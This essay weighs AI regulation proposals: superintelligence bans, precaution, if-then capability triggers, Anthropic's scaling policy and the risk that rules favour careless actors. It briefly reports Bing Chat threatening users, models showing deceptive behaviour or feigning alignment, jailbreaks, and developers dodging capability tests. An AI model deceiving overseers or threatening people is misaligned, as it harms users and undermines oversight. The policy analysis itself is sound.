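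Tegmark goes further and says that the law need not define superintelligence. It would list the harms that society will not accept, and companies would have to convince independent experts that their systems will not cause them. His example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He said it had crippled more than 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. The true history still helps his case, because a general requirement to prove safety protected American children from a harm that nobody at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had foreseen. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, refused to approve the drug without better safety data. When she first refused, in 1960, she had no evidence that it caused birth defects.

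But thalidomide already existed. Ball replied to Tegmark that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a confined setting. A ban would therefore have to exempt an approved group of researchers, giving them a monopoly, which Ball also considers dangerous. Aguirre's tiers partly answer this because many teams could study systems below the cap. How much they would learn about superintelligence depends on whether it would behave like a larger version of those systems.

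Ball also expects any legal definition to cover systems that people want. He can imagine a system that has solved every open problem in mathematics and is the world's best programmer and legal reasoner, but threatens no one. He thought it would probably exist by about 2030. Aguirre's proposal would allow such a system if its developer could show that people controlled it, but a ban on anything that outperforms humans at most mental tasks would probably prohibit it.

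### An industry too rich to restrain

Collingridge warned that a technology becomes hard to control once other things depend on it, and supporters of early rules think AI companies are already approaching that point. In TIME's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti argued that companies whose valuations are rising so fast will not stop voluntarily. Aguirre adds that they often say they favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose specific laws. Most of them opposed SB 1047, a fairly light California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lawmaking is slow even when it succeeds. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and the industry kept growing meanwhile.

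However, wide use also creates critics. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, taken about three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 73 per cent of Americans wanted robust regulation. But the poll doesn't measure how hard people will lobby, and by Stigler's reasoning the companies will lobby harder.

The argument also has a technical version, which is harder to answer. Miotti's treaty works only while superintelligence requires enormous data centres, and better algorithms and chips will reduce what it requires. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, a model that needs 10²⁷ calculations today would need about 10²⁵ in five years. A government would have to lower its cap a hundredfold to forbid the same model, and far more companies could afford to build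 it. Miotti fears that even terrorist groups might eventually manage it. A legislature that waits ten years may have the public's full support, but by then superintelligence may no longer require enormous data centres.

But the same trend weakens the cap. Aguirre accepts that, at such a rate, a limit on computation would not be useful for very long. It would provide extra time, and its supporters still have to say how they would use it.

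### Delay has victims too

A government can lift a ban on a technology that proves safe and still gain most of the benefits, but it cannot recover from permitting one that proves fatal. Aguirre calls this an "enormous asymmetric benefit" of waiting and writes that almost everyone would still receive any benefits superintelligence can bring.

"Almost everyone" excludes the people who would die before the cures arrived. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any safety assessment must count the benefits it delays, including lives saved by faster diagnosis and better hospital cybersecurity.

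The disagreement over delay depends on how much it would reduce the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8.3 billion. If a safe superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to speed, a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths, or about 0.7 per cent of humanity. By this rough estimate, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

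Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If companies would otherwise build it in 2030, the delay would last ten years and would have to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Irving, who puts the risk at 50 per cent, could easily believe that ten years of research would achieve that. For someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, even removing it entirely would save too few people to justify the delay.

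No real system would end all death overnight, and a ban on superintelligence would leave medical AI tools in use, so the true thresholds are probably much lower. Counting future generations, who would never live if humanity died out, lowers them further. But a delay might not reduce the risk at all if a careless actor used it to get ahead. The estimates are also little more than educated guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such probabilities meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. That makes it as hard to claim that the danger is low enough to ignore as to claim that it is high.

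### Sunstein's objection

A prohibition on superintelligence illustrates Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every course of action. Enforcing the ban would require sanctions and close surveillance of chips. A nuclear power that suspected a rival of cheating might threaten war, and war can also be catastrophic and irreversible. If AI research would have produced a vaccine in time for the next pandemic, the ban would also lead to deaths that the vaccine would have prevented.

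Supporters of a ban can reply that they apply precaution only to extinction, which they consider worse and more likely than the side effects of a treaty. Sunstein moved closer to their position in later work, where he defended a narrower principle for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. Under this principle, it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. He also noted that regulation can do irreversible harm. His objection therefore does not defeat the case for a ban, but it does require supporters to weigh the risk of extinction against the risks a ban would create.

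One concern is that binding rules would give governments too much power. If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, replies that states already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that forbidding one more research programme would hardly change their power. This is reasonable as long as the rule affects only a few giant data centres. Aguirre expects it to, and suggests that officials could monitor how much computation a data centre uses without seeing its data or models. But he also expects faster hardware to bring smaller clusters, and perhaps single chips, within the rule's scope. A rule that initially covers a handful of companies could eventually cover a great many computer owners.

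### Whether a temporary ban would end

The asymmetry between the two mistakes also depends on someone ending an unnecessary ban, and temporary restrictions often outlive their reasons. Congress first attached a one-year bar on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos in 1996, and was still renewing it more than 25 years later. Ball expects much the same of an AI regulator, because workers and companies threatened by a useful system would use the licensing process as a "cudgel" against it, whatever lawmakers intended. People whose lives the system might have saved would not lobby for it, because they wouldn't know it could save them.

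The proposals guard against this in different ways. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could raise the cap once developers gave strong enough guarantees of safety, or lower it if algorithms improved. The AI Futures Project names a year, which makes a permanent ban less likely, but that year may arrive before anyone has learned to control the technology. The 2025 statement sets conditions that might never be met, so its ban could become permanent. A legislature could combine a date with conditions by letting a prohibition lapse after a set period unless it voted, on fresh evidence, to renew it. The embryo case shows that such votes can become routine, but they would at least give opponents a regular chance to end the ban.

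### A duty under international law

Some lawyers argue that international law does not allow governments to wait. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. They combine it with the human right to life, which they read as requiring states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists do not agree on its probability. They also find that existing laws do not meet this duty. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans several uses of AI but does not deal directly with extinction.

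Many governments would reject the first step of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, and the version in the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures. A duty to reduce a risk also leaves states free to choose how, and a state could plausibly claim to meet it with inspections or research. The argument is therefore much stronger as a case against inaction than as a case for a ban. No international court could readily force the United States or China to comply, either.

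### How much evidence is enough

Lawmakers who block AI rules often say they are waiting for evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever appearing, because companies hold much of it and have no duty to publish it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

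They add that some harms are hard to measure and others leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth, in 1986. It is an imperfect example of a harm that leaves no record, because engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and advised against the launch, but managers overruled them.

The paper compares AI to tobacco and fossil fuels. It prints three unsigned pleas for caution and asks readers to guess the source of each. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, Fred Singer argues in 1990 that climate science is too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The third comes from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The pleas do sound alike, but by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking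 causes lung cancer. The doctor was resisting evidence that existed, whereas nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

The paper also mentions the ozone layer, which is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction gave people a reason to look for it.

Casper and colleagues also complain that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't show that the call was wrong.

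Their remedy depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules govern how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. The paper proposes fifteen measures, all aimed at producing information. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would have to register their most powerful models, submit to outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection, and courts could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had only a government AI institute.

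Such rules require some paperwork from developers, and several large companies had already promised to do part of what the paper proposes. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules at once, but they accept that it can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to delay substantive rules. A prohibition on superintelligence is about as substantive as a rule can be, so their paper only partly supports Miotti. A government not yet willing to forbid anything could adopt all fifteen of the paper's measures.

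## The case for preparing to regulate without restricting yet

Under Casper and colleagues' fifteen measures, a government would learn a good deal about AI while forbidding very little. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, build a strategy from measures like these. They argue that governments should avoid overregulation for now and use the time to acquire the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. The strategy is radical mainly because it would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open.

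### Four assumptions

The argument starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It will have military as well as civilian uses, so governments will oversee it to some degree. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so a government that waits for the technology will start too late.

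Hanson could accept the fourth assumption, since he thinks people should build a field shortly before they need it. In 2019 he would have rejected the first. Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, but Bullock (2026), restating the case in July, assumes only some possibility of transformative AI within about 15 years.

They justify the budget by claiming that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would still have an expected benefit of a thousand times its cost. For a programme costing $1 billion, that implies a benefit of $20 trillion if it succeeds, or about a sixth of the world's annual output. A technology on the scale of the industrial revolution could be worth that much, but a better hiring process is unlikely to produce so large a benefit.

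The reasoning might also justify more than they want. If a slightly better chance of a good outcome is worth almost any sum of money, it might be worth some delay to AI too. They treat delay differently because, unlike paying for more civil servants, it postpones AI's benefits, which may be as vast as the risks.

### Against the market and against precaution

Winter and Bullock think overregulation of nuclear power, one of Sunstein's cases, probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, so they have some sympathy with people who would leave AI to the market. But hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might matter as much to armies as nuclear fission did. Winter and Bullock therefore suspect that people who want no regulation at all are implicitly assuming AI will never become that powerful. If it does, governments will step in, and an unprepared government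 may well harm the industry without protecting the public, which gives AI companies their own reason to want a competent regulator.

They argue against precaution by repeating Sunstein's point that regulation can itself do harm. They add that restricting AI in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would continue developing it, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also distrust forecasts. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which they say the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. But personal computers were already common in 1992, so the example shows that Congress overlooked an existing machine, not that it forecast badly.

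Their own rule of thumb is that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. That record is a weak guide to the risk of human extinction, which has no precedent.

Winter and Bullock also oppose deregulating too early, because they distrust forecasts. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock objected that the ban would have ruled out state regulation based only on a prediction that state laws would be burdensome. If that prediction had been wrong, Congress might have taken years to lift the ban, since it passed only 27 laws in 2023.

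### What a prepared government could do

Winter and Bullock would require developers to publish some information about their models and send the more sensitive details privately to an agency. Auditors would later check that the reports were true. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring companies building the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and their defences against theft privately to the government. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. An agency that had read such reports for several years could recognise an unusual model and would know how to keep the data secret. Without that experience, it would begin an emergency by asking companies for basic facts.

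Employees may know about dangers that a company leaves out of its reports. California already protects workers who report a breach of the law, but a dangerous model may not break any law. The state's transparency law, SB 53, also protects staff who warn of catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to deal with such risks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and stayed within the law. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, so officials might hear of such a release in time to prepare.

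They would also let an agency decide which models the law covers and revise the definition as the technology changes. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new bill to cover models that cheap, but an agency could have changed the threshold without one.

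Testing requires expert staff. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and much more money, since its British counterpart receives about ten times as much. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency. With these experts, officials could check a developer's claim that a model is safe by testing it themselves. In Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock's podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), they warn that Europe risks making rules without the expertise to enforce them.

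These preparations do little good if someone steals the model. A company can hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous, and a government can order it to, but neither can stop a thief who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) from using it. Winter and Bullock would have the government write voluntary security standards and then require federal contractors to meet them.

### How a trigger works

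A prepared government still has to decide when to act, but it can settle part of that question beforehand by setting a trigger that requires certain safeguards once a model has a certain capability. AI researchers call this an if-then commitment. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* notes that Hinton, Bengio and others recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024, and Winter and Bullock list them among their flexible rules. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He is married to the president of Anthropic and has worked there full-time since January 2025.

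The capability in his example is expert advice on making weapons. He imagines a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that does catastrophic damage.

Nobody can test that directly, because a successful test would release the weapon. A safer experiment would give some volunteers the model and others only textbooks and search engines, then set both groups laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. That is slow and expensive, so most testers in 2024 used easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a useful adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model would be useful, because the real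 task is harder, so the developer then needs a better test. Karnofsky suggests starting the duty before a model reaches the line, to leave a margin for error.

The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both must not release or keep the model. An open-weight release would almost certainly fail these requirements, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with current methods.

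A team of testers, perhaps from a government institute, checks the safeguards by trying to extract the forbidden advice, and the developer passes only if the testers can't get it. Outsiders also need to check that the developer tested for the capability properly. In 2024, companies relied on their own boards and planned outside audits. Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to write proven commitments into law in as little as two years.

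People can support a trigger even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects such models soon will expect the safeguards to apply soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive can expect little expense beyond testing.

### What happened when a trigger fired

Anthropic adopted a voluntary policy of this kind in September 2023. In May 2025 it put safeguards called ASL-3 into effect against a risk much like the one in Karnofsky's example. These included filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic did so because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. But Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that more than nine months later, even after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk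 was high.

A lawmaker would therefore have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. A duty that begins when a developer cannot rule out the danger would have applied to Anthropic in May 2025, but one that begins only when a regulator has demonstrated the danger would still not have applied in February 2026. Supporters of a trigger can agree on the capability and the safeguards without noticing that they disagree about how to treat unclear evidence.

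Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking their rules. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a shared goal. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

People at Anthropic generally understood the next level of safeguards to require protection against thieves backed by a state, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. In February 2026 the company dropped its implied promise to pause, a change Karnofsky had pushed for. The promise had always included an exception in case competitors did not take similar precautions. A law could bind those competitors too, at least within one country, but if it required a safeguard that companies could not achieve, its trigger would work as a ban.

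### Avoiding the test

A developer can avoid setting off a trigger by not testing, testing half-heartedly or interpreting the results generously. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, though as a senior participant he is poorly placed to judge. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for the new policy. They add that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

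A law could deal with the first of these tactics by requiring tests at fixed intervals and treating any untested model as dangerous. Half-hearted testing is harder to prevent. Some abilities may appear only after skilled prompting or further training, so testers need the expertise and motivation to find them. The government testers Winter and Bullock want would help a great deal here.

However, the two halves of their plan conflict. Companies will share information more freely if doing so has no burdensome consequences, but a trigger imposes a burdensome duty based on that same information. Karnofsky expects Anthropic's new risk reports to be more honest because an alarming conclusion no longer commits the company to a pause. An agency that wants candid reports may have to keep them separate from the tests that activate legal duties, and run those tests itself.

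### The burden on companies

Winter and Bullock say that the Biden administration's reporting rule would have required about five companies to send "one email" each every few months. The email would take some work to prepare, but these companies already test their models and guard their weights. None of them objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. For the largest developers, the burden of reporting does look negligible. Winter and Bullock admit that audits would be somewhat more burdensome.

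Advocates of this approach give less weight to the uncertainty it creates for start-ups. Legislators probably put the $100 million training-cost threshold into SB 1047 to assure start-ups that the bill would not affect them. If an agency can lower that threshold to cover the next DeepSeek, it can also lower it to cover a start-up, and the start-up's investors will have to allow for that.

The burden also grows sharply once a trigger is met, so "negligible" describes the preparation fairly well but not the regulation a government is preparing for. Anthropic had to build its filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partners to run them too.

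### Overreach and capture

Libertarians may object that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures confer few powers worth abusing, and that elected politicians can supervise the agency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports all their recommendations but notes in *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) that a sufficiently motivated government can often turn a modest power into a much more forceful one.

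Because they worry about abuse, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War, in their view, appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But one of the safeguards they propose is White House oversight, which offers little protection when the administration is the one abusing its powers. A reader commenting on Bullock's article adds that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices much of the technology industry, is no longer independent of the president. Congress and the courts would therefore have to provide most of the restraint.

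Regulatory capture is a more ordinary danger, and hiring from the industry increases it. Britain's AI Security Institute has made recruiting researchers from leading AI companies one of its performance targets. These researchers understand the models, but they may also have friends, shares or future jobs at the companies they test. Companies have little to gain by influencing the agency while it only collects information, but they would have much more to gain once it could decide which firms the law covers or whether a model had crossed a legal threshold.

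### Preparing or postponing

Supporters of bans suspect that politicians will use preparation to avoid a decision. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical trigger, written in 2020, that would have required a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development has continued. No promise was broken, because nobody had adopted the trigger, but the example shows how a warning sign that seems decisive in advance can look ordinary once it arrives.

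The record since 2024 gives the suspicion some support. Karnofsky had suggested that regulation might follow in two years. About a year and a half later, he wrote that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. The laws that had passed mostly required companies to have and publish a safety policy.

But acting early has risks too. In *We're Not Ready*, an earlier post, Karnofsky feared that a hasty pause would stop large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and build more chips. When the pause ended, AI might advance much faster than if nobody had paused.

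Winter and Bullock advise supporters of bans to back their preparatory measures and keep campaigning for more. They see no realistic chance that the United States or Europe will soon adopt a treaty against frontier AI development, and they think a prepared government is better than an unprepared one. The advice is sound if campaigning for these measures does not compete with campaigning for a ban. But Congress passes so few laws that it might pass one modest AI law and consider the issue settled.

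Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives supporters of bans a better reason to cooperate. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". He argues that if humanity's survival might one day depend on slowing AI down, a society with no means of doing so is in effect planning to die in that case. He also warns that restraint can concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground, so being able to slow AI down does not settle when to do it.

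Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day be insufficient, but they do not specify what evidence would show this. A legislature could reduce some of that vagueness by setting a threshold, and a duty that follows from it, in the same statute that creates the agency. The duty would begin when a model crossed the threshold, or when its developer could not show that it had not, and lawmakers would have to vote to postpone it.

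## The case that rules favour bad actors

Winter and Bullock would delay restrictions because nobody yet knows which ones would help. Other critics expect restrictions to make AI more dangerous. The economist James Broughel argued this in *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, published in June 2023 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He wrote that companies such as Microsoft and Google have the money and expertise to develop AI safely, and reputations to protect, and that hindering them would most likely leave the work to "unknown—and potentially very dangerous—entities". He worried at least as much about malicious actors inside the United States who might be building AI in secret as he did about China.

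In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel accepts that extreme measures can sometimes make sense against a threat to humanity's existence, but he wants regulators to compare the risks a rule reduces with the risks it increases.

His own argument has to pass the same test. A rule makes things worse only if it adds more danger through bad actors than it removes elsewhere, so a critic has to explain how that would happen. Showing that some developers will disobey isn't enough, because some people disobey every law. Burglary continues despite the laws against it, for example, but that doesn't mean the laws cause it.

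### Selective compliance

Suppose a law requires developers to test every new model for six months before release. A careful company waits, while a careless one files a thin report and releases its model at once. Customers buy the newer model, the careless company spends the revenue on training the next one, and after a few rounds it leads the industry. States can gain in a similar way, as the Soviet Union did when it signed a treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept making them.

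The careful company may also become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race. Players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players responded to their opponent's last move. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it later abandoned, included an exception in case rivals were less careful.

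When only some companies follow the rules, the careless ones gain most, because they compete with careful ones for customers. A terrorist group doesn't compete for customers, so it gains only if the company that wins them sells a model with weaker safeguards.

However, the most important developers would find a law hard to ignore. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms building them at five to ten, which is few enough for a regulator to watch. Malicious actors seldom build such systems themselves, so a law that makes developers install safeguards can hinder them even if they ignore it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* points out that an open model's licence terms do not restrain scammers and hostile states, which already operate outside the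 law. But a law that stops the developer from releasing the model does not depend on their cooperation.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) thinks the outcome of regulating AI usually depends on finite quantities, such as how many dangerous projects a rule stops and how long it delays the rest. She suspects that people who worry about AI instead treat every force as either zero or infinite, assuming that a rule is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project and that any economic incentive to build AI will overwhelm any penalty.

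### Leakage

When rules push an activity abroad, it may end up with less supervision than before. In a hypothetical example from Lawfare, a firm wants to sell AI-generated content to a political party during an election, which its home country might forbid. A holding company in Bermuda could license the algorithm from an Irish firm, buy data from a country with weak privacy laws, rent a data centre in Brazil and send the profits to Guernsey, so no single regulator would see the whole business.

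Some leakage is legal. According to the Atlantic Council, American export controls on AI do not extend to the subsidiaries of restricted companies, so a restricted Chinese company can access a model through a subsidiary in Singapore. A company can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the output of a better one. The Atlantic Council cites Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example of how distillation may have helped Chinese developers catch up.

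Activity can also move to open-weight models without crossing a border. If a hosted service starts to refuse certain requests, a user can download a model and run it privately, where no company can see or block the requests. This shift helps malicious actors most, while activity moving abroad mainly helps careless companies and states, which gain the investment and customers that stricter countries lose.

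A rule on training AI models should be harder to escape than a rule on using them, at least until developers can train dangerous models on ordinary hardware. A user can switch models in an afternoon, but a developer who wants to train a frontier model abroad needs a huge data centre and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers.

Whether a rule favours bad actors also depends on how many countries adopt it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the world may need a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but opposes "a permanent, unilateral ban". Grace says that countries often become cautious without a treaty. Very few scientists anywhere work on cloning humans or genetically modifying babies, although either might give a country an advantage, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited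 babies' genes.

### The loss of defensive research

The skills needed to attack a computer system are largely the same as those needed to protect it. If a law restricts AI that can find software flaws, security researchers who obey it will find fewer flaws, while criminals with stolen or illegal tools keep looking. Flaws then stay open for longer, which benefits criminal hackers and hostile intelligence agencies most. American controls on the export of strong encryption raised a similar worry in the 1990s.

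*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on fast.ai, argues that open development lets more people with more kinds of expertise find and counter threats, as it has in cybersecurity. Liability could reduce that openness even without a ban. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Howell (2024) imagines a law that makes artists pay for any harm done by works that other people derive from theirs, under which few artists would release anything. By the same reasoning, a developer that had to pay for any harm others did with its model might stop sharing it with outside safety researchers.

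But a restriction can favour defenders. Posner's *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* recounts how Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model and shared it with more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, so that they could fix the flaws the model had found. A law could require developers to give defenders access first, but it would have to define who counts as a defender. Large companies like these already have security teams, while a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain a widely used program may need the help more.

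### Penalties on candour

Any law that burdens developers who get bad test results gives them a reason not to test. A company that finds a dangerous ability may have to report it and delay its product, while a rival that never tested for it can release its model on time.

A company can have a strong financial incentive not to test for problems. As an invented example, suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a problem that would cost the company $200 million in delays. Testing then costs an average of $20 million, plus the price of the test. If the fine for not testing is $50 million and the regulator catches one offender in five, not testing costs an average of $10 million. To make testing worthwhile, the regulator would have to more than double either the fine or the rate at which it catches offenders.

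Vague definitions create a similar problem because they let a company decide that an embarrassing event does not count. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning applications ready for use, but not for the general-purpose models inside them. A company can therefore be honestly unsure whether it must report a problem with a model.

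Careless companies gain because they avoid both the test and the delay. Malicious actors gain if they find the dangerous ability before the developer does.

Lawmakers can largely remove the incentive by requiring outside tests and punishing companies more heavily for failing to report a problem than for reporting one. For example, they can exempt a company from fines for a problem it promptly reports. Under a similar scheme in American aviation, a pilot who quickly reports an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. But a company that reports a model as dangerous and then releases it anyway should still be liable.

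### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed. If lawyers and auditors cost $5 million a year, they take half the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million, but only 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion. The start-up may close or sell itself to the larger company. Either way the larger company faces less competition, so it may welcome the rule even though it has to pay to comply.

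When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected businesses to oppose expensive rules, but some feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he compared the situation to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, which provides a public reason for them, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by another economist with long experience in government, finds the same kind of alliance under several administrations, though the moral arguments that win vary a good deal.

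People who worry about extinction are the obvious Baptists in AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that critics warned government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms. LeCun had made a similar complaint in 2023, when he blamed calls for regulation on the "superiority complex" of the leading companies, which implied that only they could be trusted with AI (The Decoder, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). He had an interest too, because his employer, Meta, was promoting its open models.

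The comparison with bootleggers covers two kinds of gain. Yandle's bootlegger profits by breaking the Sunday law while the bars obey it, which is selective compliance. A large AI company that asks for licensing expects to profit while obeying the law. If the company is careful, customers pay more but the technology may be no more dangerous. Capture increases the danger if the established firm is careless, or if it persuades officials to weaken the safety requirements while keeping those that exclude newcomers. Malicious actors gain nothing directly from having fewer suppliers.

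Lawmakers can reduce the burden on start-ups by exempting small developers, as Broughel suggests. Fixed costs matter less at the frontier, because $5 million is at most a few per cent of the cost of building a frontier system.

### A rush to build before the rule takes effect

If a law will restrict models trained after a certain date, every developer has a reason to train its next model sooner. A company that had planned a year of safety research might postpone it and use its chips to train a model before the cutoff. More models are then in use when the law takes effect, and their developers have built them with less care than they otherwise would have.

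Careless actors with money and spare chips gain most, since they can move fastest. Malicious actors may gain later, if someone steals or openly releases one of the rushed AI models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, described below, the danger depends on how far existing AI is ahead of safety research, so a pause does not remove the danger from systems that companies have already built.

A legislature can remove much of the incentive to finish models before a law takes effect by applying the law to existing models as well as new ones. If the law's requirements depend on what a model can do, finishing it early brings no exemption. Lawmakers can also give less notice, but that leaves careful companies less time to prepare.

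### When displacement makes a rule backfire

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when moving activity to careless actors would do more harm than good. In it, careful actors do 80 per cent of all AI development, at a risk of 1 per unit, and careless actors do the other 20 per cent, at a risk of 5 per unit. The total risk is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8.

| Case | Careful activity | Careless activity | Total risk |
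|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 20% | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 |
| The rule halves careful activity, and half of what is lost moves to careless actors | 40% | 40% | 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 |
| The rule also halves the original careless activity, and only a tenth of the lost careful activity moves | 40% | 14% | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |

If half the activity that careful actors lose moves to careless ones, and the rule does not affect those who were already careless, the rule raises total risk by a third. A rule that burdens careful actors just as much lowers total risk by more than a third if much less activity moves and there is some enforcement against careless actors.

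The break-even point is easy to derive. Let careful actors give up an amount of activity L, which carried a risk r per unit. This removes a risk of L × r. If a share m of the lost activity moves to careless actors, who work at a higher risk R, it adds a risk of m × L × R. The rule backfires if the addition is larger than the reduction, and since L appears in both, it cancels out:

m > r / R

In the example, r / R is 1/5, so a rule that careless actors ignore increases the total risk once more than 20 per cent of the lost activity moves to them. The size of the cut and the original market shares affect how much the risk changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

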